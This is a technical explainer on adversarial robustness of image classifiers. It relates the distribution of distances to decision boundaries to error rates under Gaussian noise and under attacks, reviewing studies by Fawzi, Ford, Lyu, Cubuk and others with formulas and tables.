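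With more than two classes, noise can cross several boundaries at once, so adding the separate probabilities counts some noisy copies more than once. For two boundaries that are each 2σ away, the chance of an error is 4.5% if they meet at right angles and 2.3% if they almost coincide. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derive the exact probability for a linear classifier with any number of classes. It depends on the distance to each boundary and the angles between boundaries.

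### Why random noise has to be so much longer

In d dimensions, the noise has a length of about σ√d. The chance of crossing is 16% when σ equals r, so at that level the noise is about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. This ratio is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and nearly 400 for a typical ImageNet network.

Fawzi and colleagues reach the same factor by moving the input along one random direction until the output changes. The squared components of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so each component is typically about 1/√d. A step in a random direction therefore moves the input towards the boundary by only about 1/√d of the step's length, and the input has to travel about r√d to reach it. This distance varies a lot because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary. For a flat boundary, half of all random directions need more than 1.5 r√d.

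They also study a mixture of random and adversarial noise, in which an attacker may use any combination of m random directions. The smallest successful perturbation is then about r√(d/m) long, so an attacker limited to d/100 random directions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the unrestricted minimum. On four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times this prediction. The smallest m tested was 1% of d, about 8 directions for MNIST and 1,500 for ImageNet, so these measurements don't test a single random direction.

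*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to noise that is correlated or stronger in some pixels than in others. For a flat boundary, σ in the formula becomes the standard deviation of the noise in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Noise concentrated in pixels that don't affect the classifier's output therefore adds little to the chance of error.

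### How curvature changes the probability

Noise moves an input much further sideways than towards the boundary, so even a slight bend in the boundary can change the probability of error substantially. In an invented example with 784 dimensions, r = 1 and σ = 0.5, the probability of crossing a flat boundary is Q(2) = 2.3%. The noise typically moves the input about 14 units sideways. If the boundary bends towards the input in every direction with a radius of 100, it is about 0.98 closer at that sideways distance, which removes almost all of r and raises the probability to about 48%. If the boundary bends away by the same amount, the probability falls to about 0.004%.

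This large effect requires the boundary to bend the same way in most directions. If it curves that much in only ten of the 783 sideways directions and is flat in the others, the probability of error is 2.4%, almost the same as for a flat boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that the √(d/m) relation still holds if the boundary's radius of curvature is large enough. For m equal to 1% of a large d, the radius must be a little over 500 times the distance r. Their condition for a single random direction is far stricter. They plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks, and the boundaries looked nearly flat except where two of them met. They did not measure the curvature in all directions, which is difficult in high dimensions.

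Franceschi and colleagues replace the curvature condition with a simpler one. Near the input, the boundary must lie between two parallel planes, one slightly closer to the input than the nearest boundary point and one slightly further away. If the planes are at distances 0.9r and 1.1r from the input, the noise level that gives a chosen error probability is within about 10% of the value for a flat boundary. This condition allows the boundary to have corners, as it does in ReLU networks.

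They tested the relation on VGG-19, an ImageNet network, using DeepFool to estimate the distances of 200 images. The noise came from several distributions, each uniform within a ball in a different norm. They set one constant using a linear MNIST classifier and reused it for VGG-19. The predicted noise levels for VGG-19 closely followed the measured ones, but the plot covers eight powers of ten, so an error of 20% would be hard to see.

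A further test added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 images. The noise needed for a 15% error probability should have been between half and twice √d times the adversarial distance. This was roughly true, but images with large white areas could need more noise. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels are often in the background, so their positions are related to the directions that affect the classifier's output.

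### Inferring the distance from errors in noise

The formula also works in reverse. If a fraction p of noisy copies of an image are misclassified, a flat boundary must be at distance

r = σ Q⁻¹(p),

where Q⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share p in the upper tail. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Since Q⁻¹(0.01) is 2.33, the boundary is 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, the noise itself has a length of about 5.54, more than 20 times as much.

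They compared this prediction with attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks and on ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used PGD to search for the nearest adversarial example. Most ratios of distance to noise level were close to the predicted 2.33. Some of the networks had been trained on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 network had been adversarially trained. The adversarially trained network departed most from the prediction, because its adversarial examples were farther away than its errors under noise implied.

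The match may look more exact than it is, because each plotted point is the median of 50 images, which partly averages out errors on individual images, and because the attack could not record distances above 1. For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused about 1.7% errors, which implies a distance of 0.106, and the attack found 0.12. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the output "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. This implies a distance of 0.246 to that class, but an attack reached it at 0.189. Another attack found a different wrong class, "indri", only 0.024 away, so the error rate for one class can't be used to infer the distance to the nearest boundary.

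An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clear exception. It withstood small l∞ perturbations better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78% instead of 97%. Earlier researchers had found that this network learned to turn pixels nearly pure black or white, which Ford and colleagues say violates the flat-boundary assumption.

Testing with random noise can still reveal that a defence makes attacks fail without increasing the adversarial distance. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had seemed to increase the distance because they made gradients uninformative, but none reduced errors in Gaussian noise.

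For a boundary of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a fraction p of noisy copies are errors, at least half of all noisy copies lie within σQ⁻¹(p) of an error. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23. The original image can be much farther from an error. If the boundary were a sphere of radius 5.7 centred on a CIFAR-10 image, about 1% of noisy copies at this σ would fall outside it, but the image would be 5.7 from the nearest error.

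### Later tests

Han and colleagues approximated the decision boundaries of deep networks as flat and compared the predicted error probabilities with results from 10,000 noisy copies of each image. They calculated each distance to the boundary from the logit gap and its gradient, either at the original image or averaged over noisy copies. On a CIFAR-10 network, both methods were accurate for weak noise and got worse as the noise increased. Averaging was more accurate because it accounts for how the network behaves at the distances the noise reaches. The predictions stayed accurate at higher noise levels for networks trained with a penalty on large gradients, because the penalty makes these networks closer to linear around each image.

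These results support the flat-boundary formula for weak noise, but they don't test distances found by attacks. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) provide data on such distances in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained networks to separate pairs of classes. For each image, they used a gradient-based attack to find an adversarial perturbation, then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that perturbation's length. They counted the images that the network misclassified under at least one of these random perturbations.

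The predictions in the table, which are not in the paper, assume that every boundary is flat and that the attack found the true distance. The measured values are medians over the pairs of classes, for test images on which the attack succeeded.

| Dataset | Radius of the ball | Predicted share fooled | Measured share fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 times the distance | 0.002% | 13% |
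| Fashion-MNIST | 10 times | 99% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | 10 times | 0.02% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 times | 0.003% | 41% |

Random noise was much less effective than the attack, as the √d relation predicts, but the detailed predictions are inaccurate. Attacks that overestimate the distance could explain much of the mismatch. If the true distances for CIFAR-10 were 40% shorter than those the attack found, the prediction would rise from 0.003% to nearly 60%. Overestimated distances can't explain the second row, because shorter distances would raise the prediction above 99%. In that row, some boundaries must bend away from the image, or the regions of wrong output behind them must be small.

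The formula is least reliable when the probability of error is tiny, and sampling is also difficult then. A linear classifier with r = 7σ makes about one error per trillion noisy copies. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses gradients to steer samples towards such rare errors. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses an adversarial attack to guide sampling instead. This second method depends on how good the attack is, and it can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

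### Averaging over correctly classified inputs

Tit and colleagues point out that a few vulnerable inputs account for most of the error rate over a whole dataset, which makes that rate easier to measure than these tiny probabilities. This is also why the lower tail of the distance distribution matters so much for weak noise.

The following derivations assume flat boundaries and l2 distances. Let Z be a standard normal quantity, so that the noise moves an input by σZ towards its boundary. When Z is negative, the input moves away and nothing happens. When Z is positive, the noise acts like an attacker with a budget of σZ and makes a share F(σZ) of the correctly classified inputs wrong. The average share is therefore

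P = E[F(σZ); Z > 0],

where the expression on the right averages F(σZ) over positive Z and counts zero otherwise. Averaging Q(r/σ) over the density f gives the same result.

Suppose the density near zero is f(r) = c·r^k. Integrating it gives the share of inputs that an attacker can reach:

F(ε) = c·ε^(k+1)/(k+1).

If k = 0, the density is flat with height c = f(0), and F(ε) = cε. Then P = cσ·E[Z; Z > 0]. The average of the positive part of a standard normal is 1/√(2π), or 0.399, so

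P = 0.399·f(0)·σ.

If k = 1, the density rises in a straight line from zero, and F(ε) = cε²/2. Then P = (cσ²/2)·E[Z²; Z > 0]. The average of Z² is 1, and by symmetry half of it comes from positive values, so

P = cσ²/4.

For example, if f(0) = 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can fool 5% of the correctly classified inputs, and noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors on about 2% of them. If instead f(r) = 2r, the attacker can fool 1% and the noise causes errors on 0.5%. Halving both the budget and the noise level halves these percentages in the first case and quarters them in the second.

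The power law only has to hold over distances that the noise can plausibly cover, since inputs within 2σ of the boundary contribute 98% of P when k = 0 and 92% when k = 1. No power law applies to the log-normal, because its density approaches zero faster than any power of r as r shrinks.

### Noise also corrects some errors

Even when multiplied by the clean accuracy, P does not equal the increase in error caused by noise, because noise also moves some misclassified inputs back to the correct side of the decision boundary.

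For two classes, the density g of the signed distance covers both groups. Let G(s) be the share of inputs with signed distance below s, so that G(0) is the clean error. Noise that moves an input by σZ towards the wrong side causes an error if the signed distance is below σZ. The error rate in noise is therefore the average of G(σZ) over all Z, positive and negative. If g is smooth near zero, then for small σ

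G(σZ) ≈ G(0) + g(0)σZ + g′(0)σ²Z²/2,

where g′(0) is the slope of g at the boundary. The average of Z is 0, so the middle term disappears. The average of Z² is 1, which leaves

added noise error ≈ g′(0)σ²/2.

The two rules for a density near zero give the same answer. Noise makes a share 0.399·g(0)σ + g′(0)σ²/4 of all inputs newly wrong and corrects a share 0.399·g(0)σ − g′(0)σ²/4. When the second share is subtracted from the first, the terms proportional to σ cancel, because a smooth density has almost as many inputs just on the wrong side of the boundary as on the correct side. The error rate rises only because the density is slightly higher on the correct side.

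The two-class Gaussian model can be used to check this approximation. With μ = 2 and τ = 1, g(0) is 0.054 and g′(0) is 0.108. For σ = 0.1, noise therefore adds about 0.108 × 0.01/2 = 0.00054 to the error rate, or about 0.05 percentage points. The exact formula, Φ(−2/√1.01) − Φ(−2), also gives 0.00054. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 adds 0.60 points, eleven times as much. The table gives the results, in percentage points of all inputs, for three noise levels.

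| σ, and the attacker's budget ε | Newly wrong in noise | Corrected by noise | Added noise error | Added adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.054 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 1.32 |

Doubling σ quadruples the added noise error but only about doubles the adversarial error. Using only the distances for correctly classified inputs would give the second column, which at σ = 0.1 is more than four times the true increase.

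The cancellation depends on the density being continuous at zero. If a network makes no errors on its training images, noise has no errors to correct, so the error on those images rises by 0.399·f(0)·σ when f(0) is above zero. With more than two classes, the negative side of g should include only inputs that would become correct by crossing the boundary, each placed at its distance to the correct class.

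Curvature of the boundary can add another term proportional to σ². A curved boundary bends toward the inputs on one side and away from those on the other, so noise causes more errors in one class and fewer in the other. These changes cancel if both classes are equally dense along the boundary, as they are when the boundary minimises the clean error. Otherwise their net effect can be as large as g′(0)σ²/2, especially in high dimensions.

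## Which fitted shape predicts the measured error rate?

None of the standard curves predicts the error rate well at every noise level. The most direct evidence is the 2015 experiment by Lyu and colleagues, who measured both the distances and the errors under noise for the same three classifiers. When the noise is weak compared with the typical distance, the prediction depends heavily on the curve, and the Rayleigh and the truncated normal come closest to the measured rate. When the noise is about as large as the typical distance, all the curves predict almost the same rate, which is much too low.

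### The experiment

Lyu and colleagues argued that adversarial examples rarely turn up in ordinary data because random noise seldom points in a direction that changes the output. To test this, they used the measured distances to predict how many errors noise should cause, then added noise and counted the errors.

The three classifiers were the linear MNIST ones described earlier, also called softmax models. The distances came from a line search on training images.

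The average distance alone gives a poor prediction. If every image were at the average distance of the least regularised classifier, 0.274, noise with σ = 0.1 would cause errors on only 0.3% of them. The measured error rate rose by 6 percentage points, because many images are much closer to the boundary than the average. Lyu and colleagues therefore used the Gaussian they had fitted to the whole distribution, with mean m and standard deviation v. By the sum rule for Gaussians, the chance that noise carries a correctly classified image over the boundary is

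P = Φ(−m / √(v² + σ²)),

and the predicted total error is

clean error + (1 − clean error) × P.

For the least regularised classifier at σ = 0.1, the square root is 0.181, so P = Φ(−1.51) = 6.5%. Assuming that noise never corrects an error, the predicted total error rate is 6.0% + 94.0% × 6.5% = 12.1%.

| Regularisation | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Clean error | Measured error, σ = 0.1 | Predicted error, σ = 0.1 | Measured error, σ = 0.3 | Predicted error, σ = 0.3 |
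|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2744 | 0.1511 | 6.02% | 11.99% | 12.12% | 40.07% | 25.47% |
| 0.01 | 0.4722 | 0.2531 | 6.29% | 8.22% | 10.16% | 22.44% | 17.01% |
| 1 | 1.2718 | 0.6654 | 8.93% | 9.16% | 11.61% | 11.33% | 12.63% |

The formula reproduces all six published predictions to within about 0.01 percentage points. (The paper labels all three rows of measured rates 0.0001, but the clean error rates show which classifier each row belongs to.)

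Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that the predictions fit the measurements well holds for the first prediction, which is off by only 0.13 points. But at σ = 0.3 the prediction for the same classifier is almost 15 points too low, and at σ = 0.1 the prediction for the most regularised classifier is 2.5 points too high.

### Why the close match is partly luck

For the least regularised classifier, the fitted Gaussian puts 3.5% of the distances below zero, and the formula counts those images as errors even without noise. It would therefore predict a total error of 9.3% on clean images, but the measured error is 6.02%. The published predictions don't show this problem because their zero-noise column contains the measured clean error instead of the formula's result.

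These nonexistent errors make up 3.3 points of the 6.1-point rise predicted at σ = 0.1. The measured rise was 6.0 points, so the formula must also have left out about 3 points of real errors. For the most regularised classifier, it left out too few real errors to offset the nonexistent ones. The formula predicted a rise of 2.7 points, of which 2.5 were nonexistent errors, and the measured rise was 0.2 points.

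The assumption of a single dominant direction probably explains some of the missed errors. A digit can be mistaken for any of nine others, so noise can push it across any of up to nine boundaries. Lyu and colleagues kept only the nearest boundary and acknowledged that this could make the prediction too low.

The omission matters more as the noise grows. Suppose an image is 0.27 from one boundary and 0.54 from another at right angles to it. With σ = 0.1, the second boundary adds almost nothing to the chance of error. With σ = 0.3, it raises the chance from 18% to 21%. If both boundaries were 0.27 away, the chance at σ = 0.3 would be 33%.

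The measured distances may also be too large. With ten classes, the gradient of the loss blends the directions towards several rival digits. If two rivals are equally likely and their boundaries are at right angles, the gradient points halfway between them, and the line search gives a distance 41% too long. This can't be the whole explanation, however. The formula matches the 40% error at σ = 0.3 if the distances alone are shrunk to about 40% of their measured size, but it then predicts 23% error at σ = 0.1, almost twice the measured rate.

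For a linear classifier, the exact formula from Han and colleagues covers all the boundaries at once, so it doesn't need to assume one direction. On linear MNIST classifiers, it agreed with the measured error rates at every noise level tested. They also found that the boundaries of the networks they studied were far from perpendicular to one another, so treating the nine crossings as independent would be wrong too. Applying the formula to the weights of the 2015 classifiers would show how much of the 15-point shortfall comes from the other boundaries.

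### A density that rises from zero

For much weaker noise, with σ = 0.01, Lyu and colleagues used their linear density instead of the Gaussian. They chose this level because the noise was invisible even on close inspection. With noise this weak, the Gaussian's surplus would be much larger than the real effect.

The power-law rule gives an error rate of cσ²/4 for a density c·r. The paper doesn't state the slope c, but the prediction of 0.04% for the least regularised classifier implies a value of about 16. The table shows the rise in the error rate in percentage points. The Gaussian column is not in the paper.

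| Regularisation | Measured rise | Predicted with a linear density | Predicted with the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

The linear density is clearly the better approximation, but the measured rises are too small to test it closely. The paper doesn't state whether these error rates come from MNIST's 60,000 training images or its 10,000 test images. A rise of 0.01 percentage points is a net change of about six images in the training set, or one in the test set, so the gap between 0.01 and 0.02 could easily be chance.

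### Five curves at the same noise level

Lyu and colleagues did not compare other curves, but the same measurements make this possible. The next table does so for the least regularised classifier with σ = 0.01. The half-normal and the Rayleigh each have only one adjustable number, so they match the measured mean but not the standard deviation. The other three match both.

| Curve | Matched to | Correctly classified images that noise makes wrong |
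|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Mean and standard deviation | 3.5% |
| Half-normal | Mean | 0.93% |
| Truncated normal | Mean and standard deviation | 0.38% |
| Rayleigh | Mean | 0.052% |
| Log-normal | Mean and standard deviation | 0.00002% |

The truncated normal's prediction depends on how the distribution is fitted. Cutting the fitted Gaussian off at zero gives a predicted error rate of 0.23%, but leaves the distances with too large a mean and too small a spread. Adjusting the curve to correct both raises the prediction to 0.38%.

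The Rayleigh result has a short formula. With scale s, the share of distances up to ε is F(ε) = 1 − exp(−ε²/2s²). Averaging F(σZ) over the positive values of a standard normal Z gives

P = ½[1 − s/√(s² + σ²)].

The scale is the mean divided by 1.253, or 0.219 here. For the half-normal, P is arctan(σ/s)/π, with the arctangent in radians and the scale s equal to the mean divided by 0.798. The truncated normal and log-normal figures come from numerical integration.

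The Gaussian and log-normal predictions differ by a factor of more than 100,000, although the two curves have the same mean and standard deviation. The log-normal predicts almost no errors. The measured rise was 0.07 points, so the Rayleigh prediction is the closest of the five.

This doesn't rule out the truncated normal, because the measured rise is new errors minus the errors that noise corrects, and these predictions count only new errors. Suppose the signed distances follow a Gaussian whose positive part is the truncated normal in the table. Noise would then make 0.36% of all images newly wrong and correct 0.33%, for a net rise of about 0.035 percentage points. The linear density gives almost the same prediction, even though it is zero at the boundary and the truncated normal is not. With ten classes, noise would correct fewer errors, because some misclassified images would cross into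 another wrong class.

### Stronger noise

The next table extends the comparison to the other two noise levels. It gives the rise above the clean error, in percentage points of all images, with each curve matched as before. Only the measured and Gaussian columns come from the paper.

| Regularisation and noise | Measured | Gaussian | Half-normal | Truncated normal | Rayleigh | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
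| 0.0001, σ = 0.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.0001, σ = 0.3 | 34.1 | 19.5 | 21.5 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.01, σ = 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.01, σ = 0.3 | 16.2 | 10.7 | 14.0 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 1, σ = 0.1 | 0.23 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.003 |
| 1, σ = 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.72 |

For the most regularised classifier at σ = 0.1, the Rayleigh fit predicts a total error of 9.15% and the Gaussian fit predicts 11.61%. The measured error is 9.16%. The noise is less than a tenth of the average distance to the boundary, so only the images closest to the boundary matter, and the two curves differ most for those images.

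For the least regularised classifier at σ = 0.3, the Rayleigh does as badly as the Gaussian, predicting a total error rate of 25.3% when the measured rate is 40.07%. The noise is larger than the average distance, so it reaches most of the distribution, and the curve's shape near zero hardly matters. All five curves predict a rise of 19 to 22 points. Choosing a different one can't close a gap of more than 12 points, so the other assumptions must be at fault. The same is largely true of the middle classifier at σ = 0.3, where every prediction is too low.

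In all four remaining rows, the half-normal overpredicts the rise and the log-normal underpredicts it. In three of them, the measured rise lies between the Rayleigh and truncated normal predictions. This is weak evidence that the density near the boundary is low, but not as low as the log-normal's. The evidence is weak because every prediction leaves out the other boundaries, which would raise it, and the corrected errors, which would lower it. The Rayleigh's match to within 0.01 points could be another case of errors cancelling.

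The three classifiers are also a narrow basis for choosing a curve. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues trained linear MNIST classifiers with the same three regularisation values and tested them at the same two noise levels. At σ = 0.3, in order of increasing regularisation, they found error rates of 15.6%, 11.3% and 22.7%, while Lyu and colleagues found 40.07%, 22.44% and 11.33%. The most regularised classifier also had a clean training error of 21.2% in the 2013 study, compared with 8.93% in Lyu and colleagues' 2015 study, so the same regularisation value probably did not produce the same penalty. The results describe particular trained classifiers, not softmax models in general.

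Lyu and colleagues also tested deep networks under noise but did not report distances for them. At σ = 0.3, the error of a convolutional MNIST network rose from a clean error of 0.45% to 20.17%, while that of a non-convolutional network rose from 0.94% to only 2.42%. A fitted curve would also have to account for this difference, which clean error can't explain because the network with the lower clean error did worse under noise.

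### Predicting errors under attack

Predicting errors under attack is simpler because robust accuracy follows directly from the distances, without averaging over noise. A recent example is *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025), which studies a defence that passes each image through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it.

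When Liu and Wei fixed the random noise that the diffusion model adds, the model shrank small random changes to the input to between 20% and 28% of their original size, depending on the version. They reasoned that an attack should shrink by about the same factor before it reaches the classifier. The robust accuracy should then be the share of images whose distance to the boundary is larger than the shrunken attack.

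Liu and Wei used a binary search over perturbation sizes to estimate the distances of CIFAR-10 images. They described the distribution as a zero-inflated Gaussian, a bell curve plus a spike at zero for the misclassified images. The table compares their predictions with the results of PGD attacks at an l∞ budget of 8/255.

| Version of the diffusion model | Size of a change after passing through | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
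|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 23.1% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse-only | 19.5% | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 28.1% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are good for such a simple method. The largest miss is 6 points, in a range where the predicted accuracy changes quickly with the shrinkage factor. But the predictions support using a distance distribution more than they support choosing a Gaussian. In all three cases, the shrunken attack was still strong enough to fool the model on most images, so any curve that fits the middle and upper part of the distribution would give similar predictions, even if it had a very different shape near zero.

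### Are natural adversarial examples negligible?

Lyu and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are so rare in natural data that they are negligible compared with ordinary errors, and that warnings about their danger seemed somewhat overcautious. The measurements support the first claim for very weak Gaussian noise. Noise with σ = 0.01 raised the classifier's error rate by 0.07 percentage points from 6.02% on clean data, but noise with σ = 0.1 raised it by 6 points, doubling it.

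The second claim does not follow, because an attacker can choose the direction of the perturbation. In 784 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.01 has a length of about 0.28, roughly the average distance to the boundary for the least regularised classifier. According to the five curves, an attacker allowed a perturbation of that length could cause between 52% and 62% of the correctly classified images to be misclassified. The true share may be higher, because the line search can only overestimate distances. Random noise of the same length raised the error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

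According to Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, robustness to the worst possible change matters for security, where someone is trying to cause an error, while the probability of error under random changes matters for safety and reliability in ordinary use. The acceptable error rate in ordinary use depends on the application. A rise of 0.07 percentage points is about one extra error in 1,400 images, which may be trivial for sorting post but not for a safety-critical system. Ordinary images also vary in ways that Gaussian noise does not imitate, such as rotation and shifts in position.

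Later results confirm that robustness to random changes does not guarantee robustness to attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models trained on seven datasets with 13 training methods. Adversarial training usually improved robustness to both random changes and attacks, but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. Methods designed for random changes kept clean accuracy higher but protected less against attacks.

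## Does the density of distances fall to zero at the decision boundary?

The density probably does not fall to zero for ordinary networks on test images, but published work supports three incompatible answers. Results in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) imply that the density f(r) approaches a positive constant as the distance r approaches zero. Lyu and colleagues described a density that looks linear near zero, which could mean that it falls linearly to zero at the boundary. Bosman and colleagues fitted log-normal curves, which fall to zero faster than any power of r as r approaches zero.

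The shape of the density near the decision boundary matters most for small perturbation budgets. If 1% of the correctly classified inputs can be misclassified within a given budget, halving the budget reduces that share to 0.5% if the density is constant and to 0.25% if it is proportional to the distance. The share falls to about 0.012% if the distances follow a log-normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as those for Lyu and colleagues' least regularised classifier.

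### How the error grows at small budgets

Cubuk and colleagues attacked image classifiers with very small perturbation budgets ε and measured the added adversarial error, which is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy under attack. In every case this error followed a power law, Aε^B. The exponent B is 1 if the density of distances is constant near zero and 2 if it is proportional to the distance.

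| Networks | Attack | Exponent B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, budgets below 0.2 | Fast gradient sign | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| MNIST, randomly chosen designs | Fast gradient sign | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 32-layer residual network, budgets up to 1 | Fast gradient sign | 0.99 |
| MNIST with shuffled labels | Fast gradient sign | 1.2 |
| One fully connected MNIST network | l2 version of the same attack | 1.1 |
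| The same MNIST network | PGD | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | Least likely class | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Least likely class | 1.8 to 2.5 |

The budgets are in brightness steps, and an image file has 255 of them. The MNIST designs included linear, fully connected and convolutional networks. For the shuffled-label test, Cubuk and colleagues gave the MNIST images random labels, trained a network until it had memorised them all, and attacked the training images. The exponent was still close to 1, so the pattern doesn't depend on the classes being meaningful or on the network doing well on new images.

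At a budget of 0.2, a fifth of one brightness step, the attack added between 10 and 25 percentage points of error to the ImageNet networks. Training on single-step adversarial examples protected the networks at budgets from 0.2 to 32, but barely helped below 0.2. At 0.2, the ordinarily trained NASNet-A had a lower added error than two adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training can therefore move most of the distribution outwards and leave the density next to the boundary almost unchanged.

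### From logit gaps to distances

Cubuk and colleagues explain the exponent of 1 in two steps. The first turns distances into logit gaps. Rank the classes by score for a given image, and write Δ₁ⱼ for the difference between the highest score and the j-th highest. A small attack of size ε changes every score in proportion to ε, so the gap becomes

Δ₁ⱼ − kⱼε,

where kⱼ is the rate at which the attack closes that gap. Class j overtakes the top class at ε = Δ₁ⱼ/kⱼ, and the attack succeeds at the smallest such value over all j. Cubuk and colleagues compared this prediction with the measured threshold for every MNIST test image, and the two agreed closely when the threshold was small.

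They then simplified twice. In more than 95% of successful fast gradient sign attacks with budgets below 50, the second-ranked class overtook the top class before any other did, so they kept only Δ₁₂. They also replaced each image's rate by the average rate k over the dataset. The result is

F(ε) ≈ the share of inputs with Δ₁₂ ≤ kε.

For example, if k is 20 and the budget is 0.01, the attack succeeds on inputs with a logit gap below 0.2. The distribution of distances near zero is then the distribution of logit gaps near zero, rescaled.

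### Why the top two scores often nearly tie

The second step derives the distribution of the gaps. Assume that an image's N scores are independent draws from the same distribution. For the gap between the highest and the j-th highest score to equal some small Δ, one score must lie at each end of an interval of width Δ, and the j − 2 scores ranked between them must fall inside it. Each of these has a chance of doing so that is proportional to Δ. The density of the gap is therefore

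p(Δ₁ⱼ) ≈ C·Δ₁ⱼ^(j−2),

where C depends on N, j and the distribution of the scores. For j = 2 no score has to fall inside the interval, so the density is the constant C, however small the gap. Cubuk and colleagues interpret this as an inherent uncertainty in the network's predictions.

Scores drawn evenly between 0 and 1 make a simple example. With ten classes, the gaps are this small in the following shares of cases (calculated here):

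| Gap between the top score and | At most 0.01 | At most 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| The second | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| The third | 0.43% | 0.11% |
| The fourth | 0.011% | 0.0015% |

Halving the gap roughly halves the values in the first row, quarters those in the second and divides those in the third by eight. Cubuk and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. The density of Δ₁₂ was nearly constant near zero, and the densities for lower-ranked classes fell towards zero with exponents that increased with j. For large j the exponents were usually not whole numbers, and they attribute this to correlations between the scores.

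### Does the argument survive its assumptions?

The scores of a real network are not independent, but the density of Δ₁₂ is still positive at zero whenever near-ties between the top two scores are about as common as slightly larger gaps, which is a much weaker condition than independence. Training could prevent this by pushing almost every input away from a tie.

Seguin and colleagues found that the overall distribution of gaps depends on training. For most of training, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had a distribution with a peak at zero and a long tail of larger gaps, while ordinary networks quickly developed a nearly symmetric distribution with a much larger mean. This conflicts with Cubuk and colleagues' statement that the statistics of the gaps do not change significantly during training. The finding is still compatible with the exponent, because a distribution centred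 far from zero can have a small positive density at zero, and the constant C can differ enormously between networks with the same exponent.

Replacing each image's rate with the average is a crude approximation for individual images. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the logit gap ranks images by distance in 32 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The researchers estimated the l∞ distances of 10,000 test images with a minimum-norm attack and computed Kendall's rank correlation between gap and distance, which is 1 when both put the images in the same order. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 and was at least 0.68 in all but two networks. A value of 0.68 means that the gap orders about 84% of image pairs correctly, and 0.28 means about 64%.

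Such variation affects the constant but not the exponent. If half the images near the boundary have a rate of 10 and half have a rate of 30, a small attack succeeds on the same share of images as if all had a rate of 20. The exponent changes only if the rate itself tends to zero or grows without limit as the gap approaches zero.

The gap is also a poor measure of robustness when it changes for reasons unrelated to the boundary. Cubuk and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on uncertain outputs, which made small gaps rarer but left the exponents the same. Those networks withstood direct attacks better, but not attacks prepared on a different network. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have come from direct attacks failing to find nearby adversarial examples, not from larger distances.

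A weak attack can't explain the exponent of 1, because missing adversarial examples can only make the measured share lower than the true F(ε). If the measured share shrinks only in proportion to ε, the true share can't shrink as ε² or faster over the same range of budgets. Changing the norm can change the constant but not the limiting exponent, because the ratio between an input's l2 and l∞ distances is bounded.

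The attacks on the least likely class are the exception that the derivation doesn't explain. If such an attack had to raise the last-ranked class to the top, the formula would give an exponent of 9 with ten classes and 999 with ImageNet's thousand classes, but the measured exponents were about 2. A more likely explanation, which is not in the paper, is that newly corrected images offset new errors. This attack ignores the correct label, so it pushes some misclassified images back to the right side of a nearby boundary while pushing correctly classified ones across. Cubuk and colleagues measured the net change in accuracy, which includes both effects. If the two classes are about equally common along the boundary, the terms proportional to ε nearly cancel and leave one proportional to ε². An exponent near 2 for this attack is therefore not evidence that the density falls to zero.

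### The amount of data along the boundary

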